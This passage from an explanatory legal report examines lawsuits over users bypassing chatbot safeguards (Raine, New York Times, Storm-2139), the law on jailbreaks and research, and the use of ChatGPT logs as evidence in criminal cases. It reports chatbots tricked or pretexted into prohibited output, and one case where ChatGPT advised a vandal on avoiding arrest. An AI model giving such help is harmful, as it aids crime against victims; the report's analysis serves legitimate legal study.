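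Even proof of a deliberate bypass might not win the case for OpenAI. Under California's standard jury instructions, a user's misuse fully excuses a manufacturer only if the misuse was so extraordinary that the company could not reasonably have foreseen it, and should count as the sole cause of the harm. Otherwise, the jury can reduce the damages to reflect the user's share of the fault. OpenAI would struggle to argue that a pretext was unforeseeable if its own chatbot had suggested it. California also lets minors cancel most contracts, which could weaken arguments based on the terms of use.

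On 3 February 2026, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) grouped the Raine case with 11 others against OpenAI, although the family opposed this. It paused all the cases, including any challenges to the complaints, until a trial judge was assigned. The group had grown to 33 lawsuits by 1 December, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The February order concerned how the cases should proceed and did not decide whether Adam had bypassed any safeguards.

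### New York Times v. OpenAI

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023. Its complaint came with 100 examples of GPT-4 reproducing passages from Times articles almost word for word.

In February 2024, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss part of the case, alleging that the Times had "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products". OpenAI said this person had made tens of thousands of attempts, exploited a bug, used "deceptive prompts" that broke its terms of use, and fed the model parts of the articles they wanted it to reproduce. The Times answered in March that it had simply been using the products to look for evidence of copying.

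Most of the tests don't look deceptive in the ordinary sense. Giving a model the opening of an article to see whether it continues involves no false statement. In another exchange the Times quoted, the user told ChatGPT that a paywall was blocking them from an article and asked for its first paragraph. If a tester working for the Times wrote this, the claim was probably untrue. But it was an odd pretext, because the paywall was the best reason for ChatGPT to refuse.

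The number of attempts is more useful to OpenAI. If the Times had needed 20,000 attempts to get its 100 examples, the success rate would be 0.5%, which would suggest that ordinary readers seldom got copied articles from ChatGPT. The many attempts would be much weaker evidence of deception, because a tester has to try many times to measure how often something happens. Even rare copying can be infringement.

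Outsiders can't work out the real rate, because the published examples are the successes. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a separate lawsuit by book authors, OpenAI asked for the prompts that the authors' lawyers had used in their own tests. In August 2024, a federal judge in California ordered the lawyers to hand over only the prompts and settings behind the examples in their complaint. The judge reasoned that the other prompts would reveal the lawyers' thinking about the case, which the law protects. A party can therefore publish only its successes, although OpenAI may still find the failed attempts in its own logs if it knows which accounts to search.

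In April 2025, Judge Sidney Stein let the Times's main copyright claims go ahead. At that stage, a judge has to assume the facts in the complaint are true, so he did not have to decide how the Times got its examples. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI files amended answers to complaints in News MDL case* (2025) records that OpenAI filed an amended answer to the Times's complaint in December 2025. The next stage was summary judgment, in which a judge decides any claims that don't need a trial. Under the schedule reported in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *How OpenAI may face a day of reckoning in the tort lawsuit* (2026), the final written arguments were due on 16 October 2026. The court could decide the copyright claims without ruling on whether the prompts were deceptive.

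### Is it unlawful to bypass a safeguard with words alone?

The Storm-2139 defendants allegedly gained access with stolen keys. A case against Dana, who logged in to her own account and falsely claimed to be the crossword editor, would be harder to bring. Whether her conduct could be a crime under the CFAA depends largely on *Van Buren v. United States* (2021).

Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a police database. His job gave him access to the database, but only for police work. Prosecutors charged him under a part of the CFAA that covers people who have permission to use a computer but exceed it. The Supreme Court ruled, by six votes to three, that Van Buren had not exceeded his permission. A person exceeds it by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as files, folders or databases. Van Buren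 had an improper motive, but the database was open to him. The court called this test of whether access is open or closed a "gates-up-or-down inquiry".

On that reading, the issue is whether the answer to 14 across was behind a closed gate, not why Dana wanted it. The newspaper could argue that its filter was a gate and that she opened it with a lie. Typed words can be a hacking tool, since attackers have long broken into databases by entering commands into ordinary web forms. Dana could reply that the newspaper had invited her to type whatever she liked, and that its own chatbot gave her the answer. A trained refusal also makes a poor gate if the model refuses to answer a question on one attempt and answers it on the next.

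The newspaper's argument would be much stronger if Dana had persuaded the chatbot to open another reader's private files, which are clearly a separate area she had no right to enter. If the chatbot had written the prohibited answer from its general knowledge, the argument would be weaker, because she would have obtained new text and it is hard to say which closed part of the computer it came from.

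The Supreme Court left open whether a limit on access has to be technical or can also be set by a contract or policy. If a contract is enough, violating a ban on jailbreaks in the terms of use might be a crime. But the court warned that the government's interpretation would criminalise "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity", such as reading the news on a work computer. That warning makes it harder to argue that violating terms of use should be enough to make someone a criminal.

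Even if Dana lost this argument, the provision Microsoft used would not fit her case, because it applies to people who access a computer without authorisation and she had permission to log in. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that breaking a website's terms does not by itself make access unauthorised, but that continuing to use the site after the company has expressly withdrawn permission can. Dana would therefore take a greater legal risk by opening a new account after the newspaper banned her than by telling a single lie.

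Section 1201 of the DMCA doesn't fit most jailbreaks well either. It protects access to copyrighted works, and burglary advice that a model has just written isn't a work that the safeguard was protecting for a copyright owner. Microsoft's theory that the filters are themselves copyrighted software could in principle cover more jailbreaks, but someone who talks a model into giving a prohibited answer doesn't normally get a copy of the filter. Where section 1201 does apply, a company can win a civil claim without proving that the user meant to break the law, although a court can reduce the damages if the user had no reason to know they were breaking it. A criminal conviction requires proof that the person acted wilfully and for financial gain.

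Federal wire fraud requires a scheme to get money or property by deception, so a false pretext alone is not enough. Microsoft can point to customers whose paid balances the Storm-2139 defendants allegedly used up. Dana used an account she was entitled to use, so the newspaper would have to show that a crossword answer was property and that she schemed to take it.

Terms of use give a provider an easier claim, if the user agreed to them. US courts generally enforce online terms when the user had reasonable notice of them and clearly accepted them, such as by clicking a button next to a statement that clicking means agreeing. A link at the bottom of a page often isn't enough. A breach of contract usually doesn't have to be intentional, so a provider might win against someone who got past a safeguard by accident. The user could argue that the word "bypass" in the terms implies doing it on purpose.

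Winning such a claim may not be worth much, because the provider can normally recover only the losses it can prove, and one prohibited answer may have cost it almost nothing. Closing the account is cheaper than suing. Microsoft's customer agreement forbids customers to "work around any technical limitations", but Microsoft brings no claim for breach of contract against the Storm-2139 defendants. One likely reason is that the customers who had signed the agreements were the ones whose keys were stolen.

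People who bypass safeguards for research have limited protection. Since May 2022, US Justice Department policy has been not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research or a mere breach of a website's terms. Researchers qualify only if they are trying to find or fix a security flaw, take care to avoid harm, and use what they learn mainly to improve security. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and the department can change it.

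*Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) is closer to the dispute between OpenAI and the Times. Researchers wanted to test job websites for discrimination by creating fake accounts, which the sites' terms prohibited. A federal judge in Washington concluded that this would not be a crime under the CFAA. The plan involved lying to a computer system to see how it behaved, as some safeguard tests do. But other courts don't have to follow the decision, and it didn't require the websites to allow the tests.

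Section 1201 has an exemption for good-faith security research on lawfully acquired devices and on computers whose owners have given permission. A commercial chatbot runs on the provider's servers, so a researcher would need the provider's permission. In October 2024, the Librarian of Congress, who grants these exemptions, declined to add one for research into bias and other harmful behaviour in AI models. The Copyright Office had advised that researchers' difficulties came mainly from the companies' control of their own platforms rather than from section 1201.

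That reasoning suggests researchers have some protection under copyright law, but it doesn't stop the provider from closing their accounts. The safest course is to get the provider's written permission, as the organisations that tested GPT-5.6 for OpenAI did, and to stay within its terms. A newspaper looking for evidence against the provider is unlikely to get that permission. It also might not qualify as a security researcher, because copied articles are not obviously a security flaw.

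## How have chatbot transcripts fared as evidence in criminal cases?

Prosecutors have mostly used chatbot transcripts to show why a defendant acted, what they planned, or what they knew about an offence. Whether a user bypassed a safeguard has come up mainly in civil lawsuits, because few crimes require a bypass and suspects tend not to disguise their requests. In Levenson's CNN report *How ChatGPT conversations became ‘a treasure trove’ of evidence in criminal investigations*, the cybersecurity expert Ilia Kolochenko says that suspects expect their chats to stay confidential and so ask "very straightforward, very direct questions".

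*ChatGPT como testigo* (Racovsky, 2026) reports that the Washington Post found at least 12 US cases from the past two years in which chats had become part of the court file. These cases are a poor sample for estimating how often chats help to convict anyone, because they include civil cases as well as criminal ones. One is a teenager's lawsuit against social media companies, whose file contained a question he had asked ChatGPT about a remark his father had made. Reporters are also more likely to hear about a case with a chilling quotation than about one in which police read thousands of messages and found nothing useful.

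Defendants can't count on keeping their chats out of court. In February 2026, a federal judge in New York ruled that attorney-client privilege did not protect Bradley Heppner's exchanges with Claude, partly because they were not confidential, according to O'Melveny's *S.D.N.Y. First-of-its-Kind Ruling* (2026). But a jury still has to decide what the messages mean, and people can read them very differently, as in the Palisades fire case.

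### The first Palisades fire trial

Jonathan Rinderknecht, an Uber driver, stood trial twice in 2026 over the Palisades fire in Los Angeles, which killed 12 people and destroyed more than 6,000 buildings. Prosecutors said he lit a smaller fire on a hilltop just after midnight on 1 January 2025. Firefighters thought they had put it out, but according to prosecutors it smouldered underground until strong winds revived it six days later.

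Investigators found Rinderknecht through phone location data and security cameras, then obtained more than 40 search warrants for his home, car and digital records. *Palisades Fire Trial Focuses on Digital Clues and Defendant’s State of Mind* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that the lead agent, Michael Montevidoni, went through more than 8,000 of his exchanges with ChatGPT. The agents therefore had a suspect before they had any chats, unlike the agents who used ChatGPT prompts to look for the administrator of dark-web forums. In the courtroom exchanges that reporters described, the defence disputed what the messages meant rather than who had written them.

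Montevidoni testified that Rinderknecht had used ChatGPT as a "diary". Rinderknecht complained that the rich were enslaving society and harming the planet, and asked, "Why am I so angry all the time?" He also had ChatGPT make dozens of pictures, some showing wealthy people enjoying themselves while others suffered. Prosecutors argued that he wanted revenge on society. Some of his Uber passengers described similar rants, so the jury had evidence of his anger that didn't depend on the chats. That evidence did little to show that he started a fire, because the passengers could confirm only that he was angry and very few angry people start fires.

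Judge Anne Hwang told the jurors that the ChatGPT records were not evidence that Rinderknecht had set the fire, only of his possible motive, state of mind or intent. Some of the messages made that distinction hard to keep. Montevidoni testified that Rinderknecht had asked ChatGPT for the address of DoorDash's chief executive and said he was going to kill him. Luciano-Adams dates those prompts to the summer of 2025, months after the fire, so they are weak evidence of his motive on New Year's Eve. A juror could easily take them instead as evidence that he was dangerous.

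Hwang excluded other material because she thought it would prejudice the jury, including the defendant's statement to ChatGPT that he had burned a Bible and evidence that he had threatened to burn down his sister's house, according to the Miami Herald's *In Palisades fire trial, judge bars evidence of alleged burned Bible*. In May, she barred AI-generated images of a burning city, the Associated Press (2026) reported. But in June, prosecutors cited such an image, which they said was on his phone, according to Firehouse's *Feds Tell Jurors Revenge Reason for Deadly Palisades Fire* (2026). Hwang may have changed her ruling or barred only some of the images.

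Questioned by Rinderknecht's lawyer, Steve Haney, Montevidoni agreed that he had found no searches about arson or ways of starting a fire, and no purchases of fire-starting materials. This helped the defence, because a man who confided so much in a chatbot might have mentioned a plan. But lighting dry brush with a lighter requires no research, and investigators never gained access to all of his iCloud account. The jurors also didn't know about the Bible message. Hwang worried that they would get the wrong impression, and told Haney that he could not argue in closing that his client had no history of burning things or threatening to.

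The most disputed message came from the night of the fire. *The Palisades Fire arson trial ended in a jury deadlock and mistrial* (Hannah, Watt and Andone) describes a screen recording from Rinderknecht's phone, which showed it dialling 911. He then asked ChatGPT whether a person is at fault for a fire lit by their cigarette. Prosecutors argued that he was creating a record of trying to help and an innocent explanation for the fire. The defence said he had behaved like any concerned citizen.

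Both explanations are plausible. Few people record their own phone while asking a legal question, and an arsonist might well want a cover story. But someone who had been smoking near where a fire started might also worry about being blamed and want proof that they had called for help. Investigators ruled out cigarettes as the cause, but this supports the prosecution's reading only if Rinderknecht already knew cigarettes weren't the cause when he asked. The question also fits awkwardly with his defence, which blamed New Year's fireworks.

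A few weeks later, shortly after agents had served a search warrant, he asked ChatGPT how to make sure he had deleted material from his iCloud account, according to Hayes (2026) in *ATF agent testifies linking arson suspect to dark web and AI use*. The timing makes the question stronger evidence that he wanted to hide something, but he might have wanted to hide something other than arson.

The rest of the prosecution's evidence placed Rinderknecht on the hill. Cameras had recorded his car, and his phone was the only one that consistently appeared near the start of the fire. Investigators had seized a lighter from the car. The phone data did not include Verizon's records, which the company kept for only a limited time and could no longer supply when the investigation began on 10 January. The defence accepted that he had been there. He had called 911 more than a dozen times, which a defence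 arson expert testified was normal behaviour for an innocent person.

In late June, ten jurors voted to acquit and two to convict, and Hwang declared a mistrial. One of the ten said the case had "a lot of holes". A juror told CBS LA that she didn't believe the logs proved anything (Thubron, 2026, *Prosecutors used a man's ChatGPT logs to try to link him*). She talked to ChatGPT all the time and was "angry" that prosecutors had presented the defendant's use of it as a character flaw. A law professor quoted in the Daily Journal's *Hung jury exposes challenges in Palisades fire prosecution* thought the prosecutors had assumed the ChatGPT evidence would be very persuasive.

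The juror's objection to the evidence was sound, though her view alone doesn't explain ten votes. Messages about loneliness and anger look sinister when an agent reads them aloud at an arson trial. But many people who have never committed arson may write similar messages, and a juror who uses ChatGPT every day may know better than a prosecutor how common they are.

### The second trial

Prosecutors tried Rinderknecht again in November, on two charges instead of three. Prosecutor Matt O'Brien conceded in his opening statement that nobody had seen Rinderknecht start the fire, as MyNewsLA's *Prosecutors Make Strong Case Against Palisades Arsonist in Second Trial* (2026) reports. O'Brien promised evidence from witnesses, cameras, phone data and analysis of the fire, and told the jury that Rinderknecht had lied to investigators during an eight-hour interview.

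On 20 November, the jury convicted Jonathan Rinderknecht on both counts. Yee mentions the camera footage and the prosecution's argument that DNA from the lighter matched his in *Palisades Fire Suspect Jonathan Rinderknecht Found Guilty of Starting Deadly Blaze* (2026). Jurors cited his testimony as key evidence, according to Eastman's *Jury Convicts Jonathan Rinderknecht in Palisades Fire Retrial* (2026). The court will sentence him on 17 March 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Man Who Asked ChatGPT About Cigarette Fire Liability Convicted in Palisades Fire* (2026).

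It isn't clear how much weight the second jury gave the chats, so the conviction doesn't show that the first jury misjudged them. If the second jury relied mainly on his testimony, it could have thought as little of the chats as the juror who spoke to CBS LA.

### Questions before a crime and admissions after it

In four other prosecutions, the messages concern particular acts, so the cases depend less on the defendant's general outlook. Two have ended in convictions, and in the other two the messages are still only alleged.

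| Defendant | What the messages are about | Latest reported status | Refusal or warning reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ja-Zion Robertson, Virginia | Shooting people who came onto his property | Guilty of first-degree murder, 25 years in prison | None |
| Ryan Schaefer, Missouri | Vandalism he had just committed | Guilty plea, five years' probation | ChatGPT told him it was serious, then gave advice |
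| Hisham Abugharbieh, Florida | Allegedly, disposing of a body | Two murder charges, no plea as of spring 2026 | ChatGPT allegedly replied that it sounded dangerous |
| Kim So-young, South Korea | Allegedly, the danger of mixing sleeping pills and alcohol | On trial, with a hearing due in June 2026 | None |

Schaefer's messages are the easiest to interpret because he described what he had done and police could compare his account with the damage. Tech Times UK's *'Don't Admit Anything'* (2026) reports that he damaged 17 vehicles in a university car park after a party. About ten minutes after leaving, he began an hour-long conversation with ChatGPT in which he admitted the damage and asked about his chances of arrest. Police found the conversation after he handed over his iPhone and password. The phone, the timing and the damaged cars all supported the conclusion that he wrote the messages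 and that they were true.

Schaefer pleaded guilty to felony property damage, so no jury had to weigh the chat. A trial might have raised harder questions about some of it, because a confession to a chatbot, like one to a friend, can be only partly true. In a message that Malkin quotes, Schaefer also wrote, "I got away w it last year". Unless police had a report of similar damage from the previous year, that could have been a drunken boast.

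The Florida case shows why the order of events matters. Zamil Limon and Nahida Bristy, two graduate students at the University of South Florida, went missing in April 2026. According to the prosecutors' affidavit, Abugharbieh, a roommate of one of them, had asked ChatGPT a few days earlier what would happen if somebody put a human in a black garbage bag and threw it in a dumpster. Officials later said they had found Limon's body in a garbage bag. If prosecutors can prove that Abugharbieh wrote the question before the students went missing, an innocent explanation will be difficult.

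Other questions in the affidavit are much weaker evidence. On 23 April, after the disappearances, Abugharbieh allegedly asked what "missing endangered adult" means, which an innocent roommate might ask after reading a police notice. Abugharbieh also allegedly asked whether he could keep a gun at home without a licence, which many gun owners want to know. Prosecutors can argue that the questions form a pattern, but the innocent ones don't become incriminating merely because they are listed with the question about the garbage bag.

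In Seoul, prosecutors accuse Kim of killing two men and trying to poison a third with drugged drinks. According to Landes's *Could It Kill Someone?*, she allegedly asked ChatGPT whether taking sleeping pills with alcohol was dangerous and whether it could kill someone. People often ask this for their own safety, so the question alone is poor evidence of murder, but it would be much better evidence of what she knew. If she read that the mixture could be fatal and then gave it to someone, she could hardly claim she thought it was harmless.

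Kim also reportedly changed the doses in response to ChatGPT's answers. A lawyer for one of the victims told reporters that this made the case distinctive, because Kim had "directly utilized" the searches "as a tool" in the crime. The chats alone can't prove that, so prosecutors would also need to match medical evidence of what each victim had taken with the times of Kim's questions.

Robertson also questioned a chatbot before the crime. He asked Snapchat's chatbot about shooting people who came onto his property with hostile intent, and Levenson describes the conversation as key evidence at his trial. Someone planning a shooting might ask this to find a legal excuse in advance, but a frightened person might ask the same thing. Prosecutors could use the question to argue that he had thought about the killing beforehand. The conviction doesn't show how much the question contributed to that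 conclusion.

Lawyers compare chats like these to Google searches, which prosecutors have used for years. In 2025, a jury saw Brian Walshe's searches about disposing of a body before convicting him of murdering his wife. A chat log can be more useful than a search history because it also contains the answer or warning the person received, and often their reaction to it. A search history shows what someone wanted to know but may not show which results they read.

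### Did any of these defendants get round a refusal?

No account of these five cases describes a user who was refused help with a crime and then got it by bypassing a safeguard. Rinderknecht's chats do contain a refusal of a sort. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Pushed Back on LA Fire Suspect's Vision of Burning City* (2026) reports that he repeatedly asked ChatGPT for images of a city engulfed in flames and floods, and swore at it when it told him that the scene was too violent. Swearing at a chatbot isn't an attempt to bypass a safeguard, and because making a violent picture isn't arson, prosecutors had no reason to look for such an attempt.

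ChatGPT's reply to Abugharbieh's alleged question about a garbage bag was closer to a warning than a refusal. He then allegedly asked, "How would they find out". This was a new question rather than a rewording of the first, and the reported part of the affidavit doesn't indicate whether ChatGPT answered it. The exchange may help prosecutors show that he wanted to avoid discovery, but it gives no sign that he meant to bypass a safeguard.

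In Schaefer's case, a safeguard may have failed without the user trying to bypass it. He told ChatGPT openly about the vandalism, and it criticised what he had done but then advised him on how to avoid getting caught.

A malware case in Japan came closer to a deliberate bypass. In October 2024, the Tokyo District Court gave a man from Kawasaki a suspended prison sentence for creating malware with the help of generative AI. Police said he had got what he needed from several chatbots while hiding its purpose. Hiding the purpose suggests he expected the chatbots to refuse if he told the truth. But leaving out a purpose is weaker evidence than inventing one, since people seldom explain why they want code. The court didn't need to find that he had bypassed a safeguard, because the crime was making the malware.

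A hacking case in Sydney depends heavily on chats, but not on showing that the user got around a refusal. Christopher Duff has pleaded not guilty to four counts of accessing restricted data, involving almost 9,000 sensitive documents on a New South Wales courts website. Information Age's *Sydney man allegedly used ChatGPT in court data breach* (2026) reports that police seized two laptops when they charged him in April 2025. Prosecutors allege that he used ChatGPT to write programs that downloaded the documents in bulk. Programmers often ask for such code, and a chatbot may have no reason to refuse, because the same code can collect public documents.

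In Duff's case, the courts website blocked his login at some point, and he allegedly turned to ChatGPT for legal advice. Continuing after a block could help show that he knew he lacked permission to use the website, but not that he bypassed any safeguard on ChatGPT. Prosecutors also allege that he later sought "coaching" on what to tell the police. This is weak evidence of guilt, since an innocent suspect might want legal advice too.

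Duff's lawyer said the parties may not dispute who was responsible for some of the conduct, but suggested that prosecutors must prove Duff knew his access was unauthorised, and that recklessness would not be enough. He told the court that Duff had asked ChatGPT whether "what was done was unauthorised" or a crime. Both sides could use that question. If Duff asked it before downloading the documents, he at least suspected a problem, but if he asked it afterwards, he may only then have begun to wonder. Prosecutors could establish the order by comparing the times of the question and the downloads, which would come from separate records.

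The police prosecutor told the judge that no Australian court had yet considered chats with generative AI as evidence of motive. The defence estimated that the proposed exhibits totalled at least 10,000 pages. In September 2026, the court adjourned the case for two weeks, and a longer hearing may follow.

A bypass could matter more if prosecutors charged an AI company instead of a user. In April 2026, Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had given "significant advice" to the suspect in a mass shooting at Florida State University. If that led to charges, the company might want to show that the user had obtained the advice by deceit, as it has argued in the Raine lawsuit. Prosecutors would then have reason to look for questions that the user had asked without any pretext and ChatGPT had answered.

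## Who may read the logs, and what does keeping them cost in privacy?

Police and lawyers often read a user's chats without requesting them from an AI company. The Washington Post's review of a dozen US court cases, reprinted in the Daily Herald as *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations*, found that many of the transcripts came from users' own devices. Logs on a company's servers raise a harder privacy problem, because the same servers hold hundreds of millions of other people's conversations. Under a rule that keeps Dana's chat long enough to settle whether she lied, the company would also keep everyone else's chats for that long.

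### How investigators and litigants get a log

These are the main routes in the United States:

| Route | Who starts it | What they normally need | What they can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company review | The provider | Its own terms of use | Chats and filter results |
| Emergency disclosure | The police or the provider | A good-faith belief that someone faces death or serious injury | Whatever is needed to prevent it |
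| Subpoena | Police or prosecutors | A formal demand, usually without a judge's approval | Account details such as a name and email address |
| Search warrant | Police or prosecutors | A judge's finding of probable cause | The text of the chats |
| Civil discovery | Either side in a lawsuit | Relevance to the case | The other side's chats |
| Seizure of a device | The police | A warrant or the owner's consent | Traces on the device, and often chats in an app that is still logged in |

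The provider is often the first to see a suspicious chat. OpenAI may contact the police if its reviewers find "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", according to TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026). In a Florida case, OpenAI told the FBI about Darren Zhou, who had repeatedly described plans to harm a former girlfriend. Local police found the woman and learned that he had been sending her anonymous messages, which gave them evidence beyond the chats. Zhou pleaded guilty in August 2026 and received eight years' probation.

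OpenAI hasn't said how often it makes reports like this, but it does publish how many reports it sends to the US clearing house for suspected child sexual abuse. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 for the first half of 2026. In the same six months, the company received 794 requests from governments, so its own monitoring leads to far more disclosures than government requests do.

Under OpenAI's rules (OpenAI, 2026), the US government can obtain account details with a subpoena but needs a warrant or its equivalent for the text of chats. OpenAI tells the user before disclosing anything, unless the law forbids notice or the circumstances are exceptional, such as an emergency. Investigators who don't yet have a warrant can ask the company to preserve an account's data for 90 days, and then for another 90.

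OpenAI's report for the second half of 2024, its report for the same months of 2025, and its latest totals show that requests are rising quickly:

| Government requests to OpenAI | July–December 2024 | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of chats | 13 | 75 | 146 |
| Account details only | 57 | 224 | 620 |
| Emergencies | 1 | 10 | 28 |

The figures are still tiny compared with the number of users. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed the contents of 84 accounts, or roughly one in ten million of its weekly users. Anthropic received two requests for content in those six months, covering eight accounts. These figures exclude phones that police searched, chats that lawyers obtained in civil cases, and reports the companies made on their own initiative.

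In a civil case, each side can normally demand relevant chats from the other. Getting them from the AI company is harder. OpenAI (2026) warns in its rules for civil requests that it may object if a lawyer hasn't first tried to get the chats from the other side, and that a name, phone number or network address may not be enough to find an account. If the newspaper wanted Dana's ChatGPT history, it would have to ask Dana first. If it knew only the network address behind a suspicious session, it might not be able to get the chats at all.

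### Does the law treat a chatbot like email?

OpenAI's warrant requirement is a company policy, and whether the law also requires a warrant is partly unsettled. The main US statute, the Stored Communications Act of 1986, generally bars two kinds of service provider from disclosing the contents of users' communications, as the Colorado Lawyer explains. Roughly, one kind lets people send and receive messages, and the other stores or processes data for the public. Police can obtain the contents with a warrant. The act has no exception for an ordinary civil subpoena, which is one reason lawyers in civil cases ask the opposing party first.

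Congress passed the act long before chatbots existed, but Riana Pfefferkorn, a surveillance-law scholar at Stanford, thinks it covers them. In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (2026), she points out that courts have treated website visits as electronic communications for more than 20 years, even though the user is communicating with a computer. Courts have also treated search queries as the contents of a communication, and a prompt is very similar. The warrant that led agents from a suspect's prompts to his ChatGPT account also cited the act, though Pfefferkorn concedes that the agent may have copied the citation from a template.

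In December 2026, however, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in California, found that OpenAI had failed to show that the act applies to ChatGPT, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI had cited the act as one reason to keep the Tumbler Ridge attacker's chats sealed in lawsuits brought by victims, their families and the British Columbia government. The judge did not rule that chatbots fall outside the act, so a company that argued the point more fully might win.

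A stronger objection to applying the act is that it may not cover messages a company can use for its own business purposes. In 2024, a California appeals court held in *Snap v. Superior Court* that, for this reason, the act did not protect messages on Snapchat, Facebook and Instagram. The state's supreme court agreed to review the decision. An AI company that scans chats for misuse and trains models on them would face the same argument.

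If the act didn't apply, a provider could disclose users' chats to anyone unless its contracts or other privacy laws prohibited it, and a civil litigant could subpoena the text directly. The police would probably still need a warrant under the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches by the government.

For decades, the third-party doctrine blocked that protection. Under this doctrine, people lose their constitutional privacy interest in information they give to a company, such as the phone numbers they dial. In 2018, the U.S. Supreme Court declined to apply the doctrine to phone companies' records of where a phone had been, and the Court extended that decision in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026).

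A man robbed a credit union in Virginia, and the police had no suspect. They obtained a geofence warrant, which makes a company look for every phone that was near a place at a particular time. Google first gave them anonymised data on phones within 150 metres of the credit union during the hour around the robbery. It then gave them more data on a shorter list of phones, and finally identified three users, including Okello Chatrie.

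The court held, six to three, that obtaining Chatrie's location data was a search under the Fourth Amendment. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people don't share private information with third parties "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Justice Samuel Alito wrote in dissent that Chatrie had no expectation of privacy in the data.

The majority's reasoning applies well to chats. The majority compared location history to a personal journal, and to emails and documents that users regard as their own even when Google stores them. The lead agent in the Palisades fire case similarly described Rinderknecht's use of ChatGPT as a "diary". The court also rejected the argument that users give up protection by choosing to turn on the service. But *Chatrie* concerned location data, and lower courts could read it narrowly. Before the decision,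 Pfefferkorn expected that they would, because many had read the 2018 ruling narrowly.

The Fourth Amendment restrains only the government, so it doesn't apply when a provider reads its users' chats for its own purposes or when a newspaper demands them in a lawsuit.

### Searches that start with a prompt

*Chatrie* established that a geofence search is a search under the Fourth Amendment, but left lower courts to decide whether the warrant in that case was valid. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the open questions are whether the police had good enough reason to search (probable cause) and whether the warrant described closely enough what they could take (particularity). Both questions are difficult when investigators know a prompt and want to find out who wrote it.

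Courts disagreed about such searches before *Chatrie*. In *United States v. Smith* (2024), a federal appeals court held that geofence warrants are always unconstitutional, because the company has to search everybody's data to find a few people. Others have considered keyword warrants, which ask a search engine who typed certain words:

- In *People v. Seymour* (2023), Denver police had asked Google who searched for the address of a house before someone set it on fire and killed five people. The Colorado Supreme Court held that the state constitution protects people's search histories, but it allowed the evidence because the police had relied on the warrant in good faith.
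- In *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025), Pennsylvania's highest court allowed evidence from a keyword search in a rape case. The lead opinion reasoned that ordinary users have no reasonable expectation of privacy in what they type into Google.

The Pennsylvania reasoning is harder to defend after *Chatrie*, because it relies on the idea that users have voluntarily given their searches to a company.

The known ChatGPT warrant sought one user, and an agent already had that user's exact exchanges. Pfefferkorn warns that if OpenAI can find one account that sent a prompt, it can presumably list every account that did. News organisations suing OpenAI allege that the company hid for two years that it had tools for searching ChatGPT's replies for their material, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. If they are right, OpenAI already has some of what it would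 need to search across many users.

The harm from searching logs for everyone who sent a particular prompt depends largely on how common the prompt is. Suppose 50,000 people ask a chatbot in one month whether sleeping pills are dangerous with alcohol, and one of them is planning a poisoning. A warrant for all the names would expose 49,999 other people, many of them worried about their own health, and the police still wouldn't know whom to suspect. A warrant for an unusual 300-word passage sent on a known date would probably identify one account or none.

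In both cases, the company has to search everyone's logs. The court in *Smith* considered that an insurmountable problem. One could object that a computer matching text reveals nothing about the people whose chats don't match. That objection is fairly convincing if the police search for one exact passage, but much less so if they can keep searching for new phrases. A judge could reduce the harm by adapting the steps in *Chatrie*, so that the provider first reports only the number of matches and identifies nobody if there are too many.

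Pfefferkorn's warning about growth is also well founded. Once Google began complying with geofence warrants, they grew to more than a quarter of all the warrants it received in the US. Google eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer comply. An AI company could likewise make its logs impossible to search across users, but that would make it harder to notice one attacker sending variations of a prompt from 50 accounts.

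### How European law differs

OpenAI serves users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland through an Irish company. Except in emergencies, that company requires a judge-approved order under Irish law even for account details, which US police can get with a subpoena. Police outside Ireland generally must use government-to-government channels. An EU regulation on electronic evidence, scheduled to apply from August 2026, lets authorities in one member state send orders directly to some kinds of online service in another, but its drafters weren't thinking of chatbots.

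The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, also limits how long companies may keep chats that could serve as evidence. A company needs a legal ground for keeping personal data, and may keep it only as long as necessary for a stated purpose. Preventing misuse can be such a purpose, so a provider could probably justify keeping flagged chats longer than others. It would struggle to justify keeping everyone's chats for years in case one became evidence. The US has no general federal limit on how long a company may keep chats.

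The GDPR lets people demand a copy of their personal data, which may help someone accused of a bypass. The EU's highest court held in *Nowak* (2017) that an examiner's comments on an exam script are the candidate's personal data. A filter's score for Dana's message looks similar, so if she lived in Dublin, she could argue that the provider had to give her the score as well as the text. The provider might object that this would reveal how its filter works.

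Under the GDPR, people can also have their data erased in many situations, though not when a company needs it for legal claims. A foreign court's order generally isn't a sufficient reason to transfer data abroad. A company can therefore be in a difficult position if an American judge orders it to keep or disclose the chats of users around the world.

### Deleted chats and the New York Times lawsuit

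In the New York Times's copyright case, *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025), Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI on 13 May 2025 to keep all the output logs it would otherwise delete. The order applied even if the user had asked for deletion or "numerous privacy laws and regulations" required it. Willison points out in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* that it also covered temporary chats and API output. Customers with zero data retention were exempt.

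The news organisations feared that people who had used ChatGPT to read their articles without paying would delete the evidence. In June, Judge Sidney Stein called this a "permissible inference" and upheld the order requiring OpenAI to preserve user data, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

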